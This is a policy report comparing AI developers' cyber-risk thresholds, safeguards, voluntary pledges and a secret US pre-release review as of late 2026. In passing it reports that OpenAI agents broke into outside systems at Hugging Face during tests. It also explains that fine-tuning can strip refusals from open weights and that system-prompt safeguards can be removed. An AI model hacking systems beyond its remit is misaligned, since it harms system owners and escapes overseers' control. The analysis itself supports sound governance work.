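|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.8% | 88.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 85.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 42.0% | 83.4% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.5% | – | 67.0% |

The ExploitGym result is the most important, because in that test a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Argon roughly equalled Astra. Carbon also beat GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 48.5 per cent and which OpenAI at first gave to only a few approved customers. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 90.5 per cent on SEC-bench Pro, against 88.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, another model that OpenAI rated Critical.

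Like other company-reported scores, these may not be directly comparable. Google's figures for Astra on ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro match those published at Astra's launch, so the two companies may have used different tools and budgets. Safeguards can also affect a score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 per cent on CWE-bench, nine points below Opus 5.5. It may be worse at the task, or its classifiers may have blocked some questions.

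Google wouldn't have to give Carbon its top rating even if Carbon's scores matched Astra's, because OpenAI also relied on long tests in which Astra broke a hardened browser and an operating system, and Google's threshold depends on expected harm. The staged release also doesn't show that Argon or Carbon reached the critical level, since Google keeps safeguards in place for models below it.

The public version of Argon is meant to refuse harmful requests. Google also monitors the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop it partway through a task. Before high-risk training or tests, the company isolates and seals the environments the model runs in, to guard against accidents like OpenAI's in July. The safety report covers outside testing for cyber risks, and separately assesses how many kinds of harmful cyber request the safeguards catch and how well they withstand jailbreaks. Google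 also has a programme for vetted defenders, and overall uses most of the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

### Meta's rule and the choice of open weights

Meta's 2025 framework uses the same risk levels for open-weight and closed models, but the consequences are stricter for open-weight models. If Meta judges a model high-risk, it can't release the model until safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. For a closed model, those safeguards can include classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks, but none of these works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

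If a model met Meta's Cyber 2 by reliably exploiting critical zero-days before defenders could fix them, Meta could plausibly argue that the risk was moderate as long as the model stayed on Meta's servers and only vetted users could ask for exploits. This would be much harder to argue if Meta published the weights. A strict reading of the framework would therefore push Meta towards closed releases as its models get better at hacking, even though the framework doesn't mention open weights.

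Meta's ratings for its Muse models are unknown, so nobody can tell from how it released them whether cyber risk influenced the decision. A company may also keep its weights private for commercial reasons.

### xAI's limit on answers

xAI's main number, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries, measures how a model behaves and not what it can do. A new Grok model could be ten times better at writing exploits than the last one and stay within the limit, provided it refused as often. Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds, the same improvement could change the model's rating.

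xAI does publish some evidence about its models' cyber abilities. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that outside testers found Grok 4 worse than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack. That finding dates from August 2025, before any model had completed AISI's range The Last Ones, so it is weak evidence about xAI's current models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated the same day as the announcement of Mythos Preview, includes a cyber assessment under the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

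Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together. If xAI tested only the single-agent mode, it could underestimate what customers would get from the multi-agent mode. For comparison, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper copies when it searched for flaws in a browser.

xAI's safeguards depend heavily on what users reveal about their intentions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) explains that a model sees too little context to tell malice from curiosity in many cases. The company therefore instructs it to decline requests that show "clear intent" to cause severe, imminent harm, with hacking among the examples, and puts extra emphasis on refusing to help develop cyber weapons. OpenAI gives more weight to who the user is, and Anthropic to the type of task.

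A consultant might want an exploit for a known flaw to check a client's patch. OpenAI would ask him to pass its vetting, and Fable 5's classifiers should block his request. Grok might help because he shows no intent to harm anyone, unless it treated the exploit as a cyber weapon. Grok would probably respond the same way to a thief who gave the same explanation.

xAI puts this refusal policy in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests with the policy than without it, and the company could see the model reasoning about the policy before it answered. This kind of safeguard is cheap and easy to update. But whoever controls the system prompt can remove it, so it offers no protection if somebody steals the weights.

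Whether a model meets xAI's 1-in-20 limit depends on which requests are tested. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with several steps, Grok 4 Fast complied in 8 to 10 per cent of cases. That is up to twice the limit, but it doesn't necessarily breach xAI's rule, because the rule applies to a different set of requests. On AgentDojo, which tests attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, at most 3 per cent of attacks succeeded.

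### Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have no known cyber thresholds. None of the four was among the twelve companies with published frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey. By contrast, every member of the Frontier Model Forum has a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

China has a framework with warning levels, written by a research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a safety organisation, Concordia AI. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025, sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine use with monitoring. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control access, and beyond the red line it should suspend development or release. In the laboratory's 2025 tests, no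 model crossed the yellow line for hacking.

Under the framework, a model's risk depends on where it is used, who might misuse it and what it can do. The same exploit-writing model can therefore pose different risks behind a classifier and on a criminal's own computer. This makes the framework well suited to open-weight models, but it doesn't bind the companies that publish them.

Without the developers' own ratings, outside tests are the best evidence. On The Last Ones in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got slightly further on average than Claude Opus 4.6 but not as far as the April version of Mythos Preview. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was further behind. So more than three months after Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview, the best of these open-weight models hadn't matched it at long attacks.

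Estimates of how many months open-weight models lag vary with the tasks tested. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed as well on individual cyber tasks as a model released five months earlier, while The Decoder reported a gap of four months for open-weight models in general. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 covers five fields, not just hacking. There is no comparable estimate for Alibaba's models.

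If a gap of four to eight months also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between August and December 2026. This estimate is rough because performance in some areas doubles every eight months, according to AISI, and a single unusually strong model can temporarily widen the gap. But it suggests how long defenders have to fix flaws a restricted model finds before anyone can download a tool that finds them too.

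### What changes when the weights are public

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or can supervise, so the developer can check the account behind each request, run a classifier, record what happened and refuse to answer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see the requests or spot suspicious patterns in them.

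Some safeguards, mainly the refusals a model learned in training, are part of the weights. They remain after the weights are downloaded, but further training can remove them. OpenAI has shown how well this works with its own models. GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted nearly all the advanced hacking requests that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol refused. With public weights, a criminal group can attempt similar training. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse, but the same material teaches the model skills that defenders use.

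Publishing a model's weights can't be undone either. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in June, and the new classifier covered every user when the model returned. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the government's order could have stopped new downloads from Anthropic, but existing copies would have kept working. The fix would have covered only people who chose to install the new version, which attackers would have had no reason to do.

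Open-weight release undermines any comparison based on safeguards. Most companies allow the release of a model that exceeds their cyber threshold if safeguards reduce the risk enough. But the developer of an open-weight model has to assume that users will remove most of those safeguards, so asking whether the model is safe to release is almost the same as asking whether it is dangerous without them.

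The developer would also have to test for abilities the model could gain after release. Users can train a downloaded model on exploits, connect it to better hacking tools and let it run for as long as they can pay for the computing. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have identical models that solve 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and both set their threshold at 50 per cent. Six months later, better tools raise the score to 55 per cent. Alder, whose model is closed, can test it again and restrict it. Birch has published its weights, so it can record that the model has crossed the threshold but can't restrict the copies people have already downloaded.

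Open weights have advantages for defence. A hospital can analyse its own software without sending confidential code to another company, and an independent researcher can use the model without being vetted. Large models need expensive hardware, which many attackers would have to rent, and rental companies could check their customers. But the developer wouldn't control those checks, and a well-funded group could buy its own hardware.

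A developer can still release an open-weight model in stages. It could first offer the model on its own servers, give defenders several months to use it, and publish the weights once software makers have fixed the worst flaws. This would resemble Google's head start for Carbon, except that publishing the weights could not be undone.

### The strongest public models

The table covers each developer's strongest public model for which there is evidence, as of early December 2026. "Unknown" marks a gap in the evidence, so the developer may still have a rating or rule. The table lists Carbon for Google because the access terms for Neon are unknown.

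| Developer and model | Cyber classification | Published evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | System card; solved AISI's Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs | Public; vetted users can get more cyber help through Daybreak |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown; Mythos 5.1 was in Tier 1, the lower of two | System card with a section on cyber | Public; Fable 5 blocked most exploit work, but the exact rules for 5.2 are unknown |
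| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown; Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold but not the critical level | Three cyber benchmarks; a safety report on Argon | Defenders first, then wider release; Fairwind for vetted defenders |
| Meta, Muse models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Unknown; xAI's main limit concerns refusals | System card with a cyber assessment | Public; any special access for defenders is unknown |
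| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | No known threshold | AISI: level with a model five months older on single tasks | Anyone can download the weights |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | No known threshold | AISI and CAISI: 1 complete attack in 10 on The Last Ones | Anyone can download the weights |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | No known threshold | Average of 11 out of 32 steps on The Last Ones | Anyone can download the weights |
| Alibaba, Qwen models | No known threshold | Unknown | Weights available for many models; terms for the strongest unknown |

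## Have shared pledges produced a common standard?

Two shared pledges have given developers' safety frameworks a similar structure but not a common cyber threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds each would choose for itself. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and audits.

### What companies promised in Seoul

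Companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, among the signatories. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR counts four newcomers, which makes twenty signatories.

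*Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists three promises about thresholds. Each company would explain in its framework the point at which a risk, unless mitigated, would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable, and how it would stay below that point. It would not develop or deploy a model if mitigations couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. It would also publish details of its thresholds before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025.

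Each signatory therefore decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Suppose Alder's threshold is the takeover of a single hospital's network, while Birch's is a blackout across a whole country. If both build a model that can take over the hospital's network but can't cause the blackout, and neither has effective safeguards, Alder has to stop, while Birch can go ahead without breaking its pledge.

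The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Freshfields' summary of the companies' promises includes no similar commitment.

Many signatories also missed the deadline. Only twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu are missing from METR's list. Zhipu's absence matters most for hacking risk because, under its new name, it has released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and still has no known cyber threshold.

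### What the published frameworks share

METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered three of them. By December 2025 it could compare twelve, and it looked for nine elements in each.

| Element | Policies that have it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | – |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | – |
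| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Every company promises safeguards and a way to revise its policy, but fewer make commitments that could require them to give up a product. Amazon, Cohere and Naver agreed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, yet METR found no conditions for halting development in their policies. They might still stop, but readers can't tell from the policies when they would.

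Full elicitation is the rarest element, although without it a company may not notice that a model has crossed its threshold.

Six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This common structure has not produced a common cyber threshold. G42's summary of its threshold refers only to a model whose capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". Read literally, that covers a model that writes convincing phishing emails, which would fall far below OpenAI's High level. Anthropic's current scaling policy has no cyber threshold, although the version METR examined covered hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's claim of an "emerging consensus" on cyber thresholds likewise does not establish that developers set them at the same level.

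METR notes that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular uses, not only catastrophic ones, and xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks than most developers do.

### Grading the frameworks

METR's table records whether a policy has an element, not how good the element is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

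Under the criteria, a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then sets a threshold for a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. In cybersecurity, the sign might be a model's success rate on a cyber range, and the standard might be the share of jailbreak attempts that the safeguards stop. If a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards have to meet the standard, and the company has to explain why that would keep the risk within its limit. If the company can't meet the standard, it pauses.

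No company came close to this ideal. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion from the companies' frameworks. That is three times the median score.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
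|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis of risks, including thresholds | 39% | 17% |

The area that includes thresholds has the lowest combined score, so companies have less to copy from one another there. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" give companies further discretion, even over whether to pause development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

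There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public although its written policy didn't require this, so nobody could have predicted the decision from a grade for that policy. The researchers also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Rankings also depend on how the grader weights each criterion. A company with a precise cyber threshold but no risk officer could rank above or below one with a risk officer but no precise threshold, depending on the weights.

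A company might also object to being measured against aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The comparison with the best practices of other AI companies partly answers this objection, because each of those practices is already in use at one or more developers. The researchers also published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disputes a score can point to the quotation or reason it thinks is wrong.

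The organizations that grade AI companies have no common standard either. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six fields and covers much of a company's conduct beyond its framework. An earlier proposal had seven criteria with grades from A to F. A company's position in one ranking is therefore a poor guide to where it would stand in another.

Companies can also state their cyber thresholds equally clearly and still accept very different levels of risk. Suppose Alder accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that its model causes a billion-dollar attack, while Birch accepts a one-in-ten chance. Both could get full marks for clarity because both state a probability and a severity. Outsiders could at least see that Birch accepts a hundred times as much risk, which they couldn't if both companies had just called their risk "acceptable".

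### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact that followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four points, under which each company would:

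1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure that the models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended;
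4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first point requires a company to watch for models that could help hackers and for models that break into systems on their own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. But none of the four points, as reported, sets a threshold for hacking ability or specifies a restriction for models that reach one, so a company could set its own threshold at any level, however high, and still comply.

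The accord addresses a weakness in governance that Stelling and colleagues found. The gap between the best practices and the median was widest in that area, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. If the signatories carry out the second, third and fourth points, most of them will have firmer oversight than their 2025 frameworks described. How much would change is uncertain, because some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

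An audit of this kind checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Suppose Alder designs its classifiers to block 99 per cent of requests for exploits, and Birch designs its own to block 80 per cent. If an auditor finds that both meet their targets, both companies pass, although a forbidden request is twenty times as likely to get an answer from Birch's model as from Alder's. If Alder's classifiers slipped to 95 per cent, Alder would fail the audit, even though its controls would still be much stricter than Birch's.

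Amazon and Microsoft both have cyber thresholds, but neither is among the six signatories. Nvidia signed, although METR found no capability thresholds in its framework. No Chinese developer took part.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor the accord, and said he would soon name someone to oversee it. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its four steps into law.

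The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, and Amodei added that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the work was finished.

### The case for self-regulation, and the doubts

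Supporters of self-regulation argue that it can keep up with the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The history of cyber tests supports their argument. A law setting a pass mark on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in 2025 would have needed rewriting within months, while a company can revise its framework in weeks.

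Self-regulation may also leave more room for safety work. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including innovation that makes models safer and more secure. Trump made a more practical argument for self-regulation, saying that the models were so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them.

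In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The reported terms don't settle who chooses the auditor, whether anyone outside the company sees the findings, or what happens to a company that fails.

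The harder objection is about developers' motives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubts that it is wise to trust self-policing so much, and wants assurance that the leading developers' intentions match the public's interests. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. The executives could have ignored the same warnings from an internal team of the kind the accord describes. The board committee might help, because the team and the auditors would report to directors as well as to the executives who want to release the model.

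Auditors also face a technical problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The UK's AI Security Institute ran into this problem with its Zero Energy range. An auditor using an outdated test could honestly certify that a company's monitoring works while missing what the model can do.

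Other critics want the state to help ensure that companies keep their promises. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight, and Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) stresses the need to make AI companies decide in the public interest. These arguments mainly concern compliance. Enforcement alone wouldn't make cyber thresholds comparable, because a regulator could hold each company strictly to a threshold that the company had chosen.

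### A standards body of the companies' own

Three of the signatories had already begun work on a more ambitious project, a standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on this with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

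The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modeled on FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The comparison probably overstates SAFA's authority. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which is supervised by a federal regulator and can fine or expel its members. A developer that disliked SAFA's standards could presumably stay out.

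*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), published on a Chinese financial news site, describes the plan in more detail. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Its planners hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the government's testers at CAISI, which some planners thought had too few resources.

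SAFA would also set benchmarks for deciding which models need an assessment. This is the closest that any of the companies' joint plans comes to a shared threshold. If, for example, SAFA required outside testing for any model that solved half of a fixed set of eight-hour hacking tasks with a fixed computing budget, Alder and Birch would have to use the same definition and measurement. Whether a model met the threshold would no longer depend on how thoroughly each company had tested it, though the companies could still choose different restrictions.

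SAFA's planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers would have little say in its rules. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public concern without solving the problem.

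### Definition, measurement and consequence

The pledges have done least to define a cyber threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed pledges in Seoul, but more than two years later their thresholds still measured different things. In August 2026, the same developers agreed to a voluntary government review that has its own thresholds, but the administration doesn't plan to publish them, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

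Shared pledges have done slightly more to standardize restrictions. Every Seoul signatory agreed not to develop or deploy some models, a real commitment for a company that wants to sell them. But it applies only when the company decides that its safeguards can't keep the risk below its own threshold. The pledge didn't require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, and it allowed OpenAI to release Astra in September, because each company judged the risk acceptable under its own rules.

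The 2026 pledge could make the most difference in measurement. If one evaluator tested several signatories' models with the same tasks, tools and budget, outsiders could compare the results, as they already can with some of the AI Security Institute's tests. The pledge's reported terms don't require this, so companies can choose different auditors, who can use different tests.

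## Have governments supplied a shared threshold?

A US executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to set a single cyber threshold for all participating developers, but the threshold is secret and participation is voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have public rules backed by law, but those rules leave each developer to choose its own threshold.

### The executive order of June 2026

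President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a four-step process.

Agencies use a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting White House advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. If it has, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive it early.

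The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may happen long before the public release. Suppose Alder plans to give a new model to 40 banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. The government could have the model from 1 September. The order doesn't require any gap between the October and December releases, so Alder could release it to the public the day after its partners get it.

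The order doesn't list the safeguards that a covered model needs, either. At OpenAI, a Critical rating is supposed to stop development until the company specifies adequate protections, but designating a model as covered leads only to government access and a joint choice of partners. The order is partly meant to get such models to defenders, and it tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

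The third section ends by stating that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Cooley adds, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, that the order creates no new civil liability. A developer could therefore ignore the whole process without breaking any rule in the order.

### The framework of August 2026

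The administration met its deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process would see the details.

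According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to release.

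The reported definition may not work like a fixed benchmark score, because "state of the art" depends on what other companies have built. Suppose one company, Alder, submits a model in August that solves 60 per cent of the government's hardest tasks, more than any other model. In December, another company, Birch, finishes a model that also solves 60 per cent, but by then the best model solves 80. Birch's model is as dangerous as Alder's, yet it may no longer be state of the art. A fixed threshold of 60 per cent would cover both. Nobody outside the process knows which approach the government uses, or whether it combines them.

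Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which the companies' release rules mostly don't. But a limit that applies for a month before release wouldn't cover earlier tests, when a model can also cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

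OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting, and Nolan reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. The government hasn't published a list of participants. The NSA's deputy director didn't name any when he discussed the programme later that month, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

There is no official list of reviewed models either. Three cases are public, and two of them came before the framework was ready.

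| Model | Government involvement | Access that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Export-control directive, 12 June | Suspended; about 100 companies and federal agencies from 26 June |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Preview before launch, then a request in June to limit the release | About 20 organisations approved by the government, then wider release |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary review before release | Public release on 3 September |

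The figures for the first two come from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

Other evidence suggests that the government has been more active than this. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of government documents that includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September. The messages identify trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release, though the index doesn't name the models. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, so the joint choice seems to work by companies proposing customers and officials clearing them.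 This was happening five weeks before the framework was finished.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

Critics from different political camps say that the programme is a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on 26 June, citing that month's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and limited release of GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion about the August framework, calling it "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same argument in a published comment to Nolan's readers, and expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules.

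The GPT-5.6 case is the better evidence, because OpenAI received no formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman told employees the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Tom's Hardware relayed a claim from unnamed sources that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without prior approval. If that is accurate, OpenAI had good reason to believe it needed permission.

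The government's order rules out a licensing requirement. OpenAI also described its June decision as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. One of Axios' sources said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's decision.

Just Security makes a legal point that also supports the government's side: a compulsory permit system would need either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. Without one, the courts would quickly block it. But the Commerce Department didn't rely on the order when it acted against Anthropic. It used export-control powers that, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), nobody had used before to control access to an AI model, and it gave the company 90 minutes to comply. A government with that power has little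 need for a licensing rule, because a developer that rejects a voluntary request has to consider how the government might respond.

A licence and a voluntary review differ most clearly when a developer refuses. Meta came closest to testing this. In June, after OpenAI, Google and others had submitted models for review and Meta had not, the White House publicly urged Meta to join them, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. This pressure was much milder than what Anthropic faced. No company is known to have submitted a model, received an objection and released it anyway.

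The critics are probably right about June 2026, when OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models overnight. The evidence for their view since August is weaker. OpenAI gave Astra its highest possible cyber rating and released it to the public the day after Altman praised the review. If the framework is a licensing system, Astra passed, but outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for changes first.

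### The lawsuit over the secret framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. In its complaint, it describes "a secret de facto regulatory regime" and asks for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

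Protect Democracy argues that secrecy stops the usual checks on government from working. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and a company not chosen as a trusted partner can't find out why. Safety researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in can't tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, and unpublished criteria would make favouritism hard to detect.

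On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. When asked for the programme's legal basis, the government cited a draft of an executive order from May, which it also withheld.

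Bot Mutiny lists the government's grounds for withholding the document, which include national security, confidential business information and privileged advice to the president. The national security exemption protects properly classified material. In August, however, an unnamed White House official defended the decision not to publish by saying the government needn't broadcast things just because they are unclassified. That defense is hard to reconcile with the national security claim unless officials later classified all or part of the document. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

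Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy wouldn't reveal the cyber threshold. The organisation says it is seeking only the procedures around the classified benchmarks, not the benchmarks themselves or the levels they set.

### A yardstick that outsiders can't see

A government benchmark could solve most of the measurement problem for participating companies, because the NSA could test every model under the same conditions. Testing shortly before release also helps, because the version tested is then close to the one customers get. AISI's two sets of results for Mythos Preview showed how much difference the version can make.

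Secrecy also has technical advantages. Developers can't train a model on tests they have never seen, even by accident, so a classified benchmark should stay useful longer than a public one such as ExploitBench. Keeping the tests secret also avoids publishing any working attacks on real systems that they may contain.

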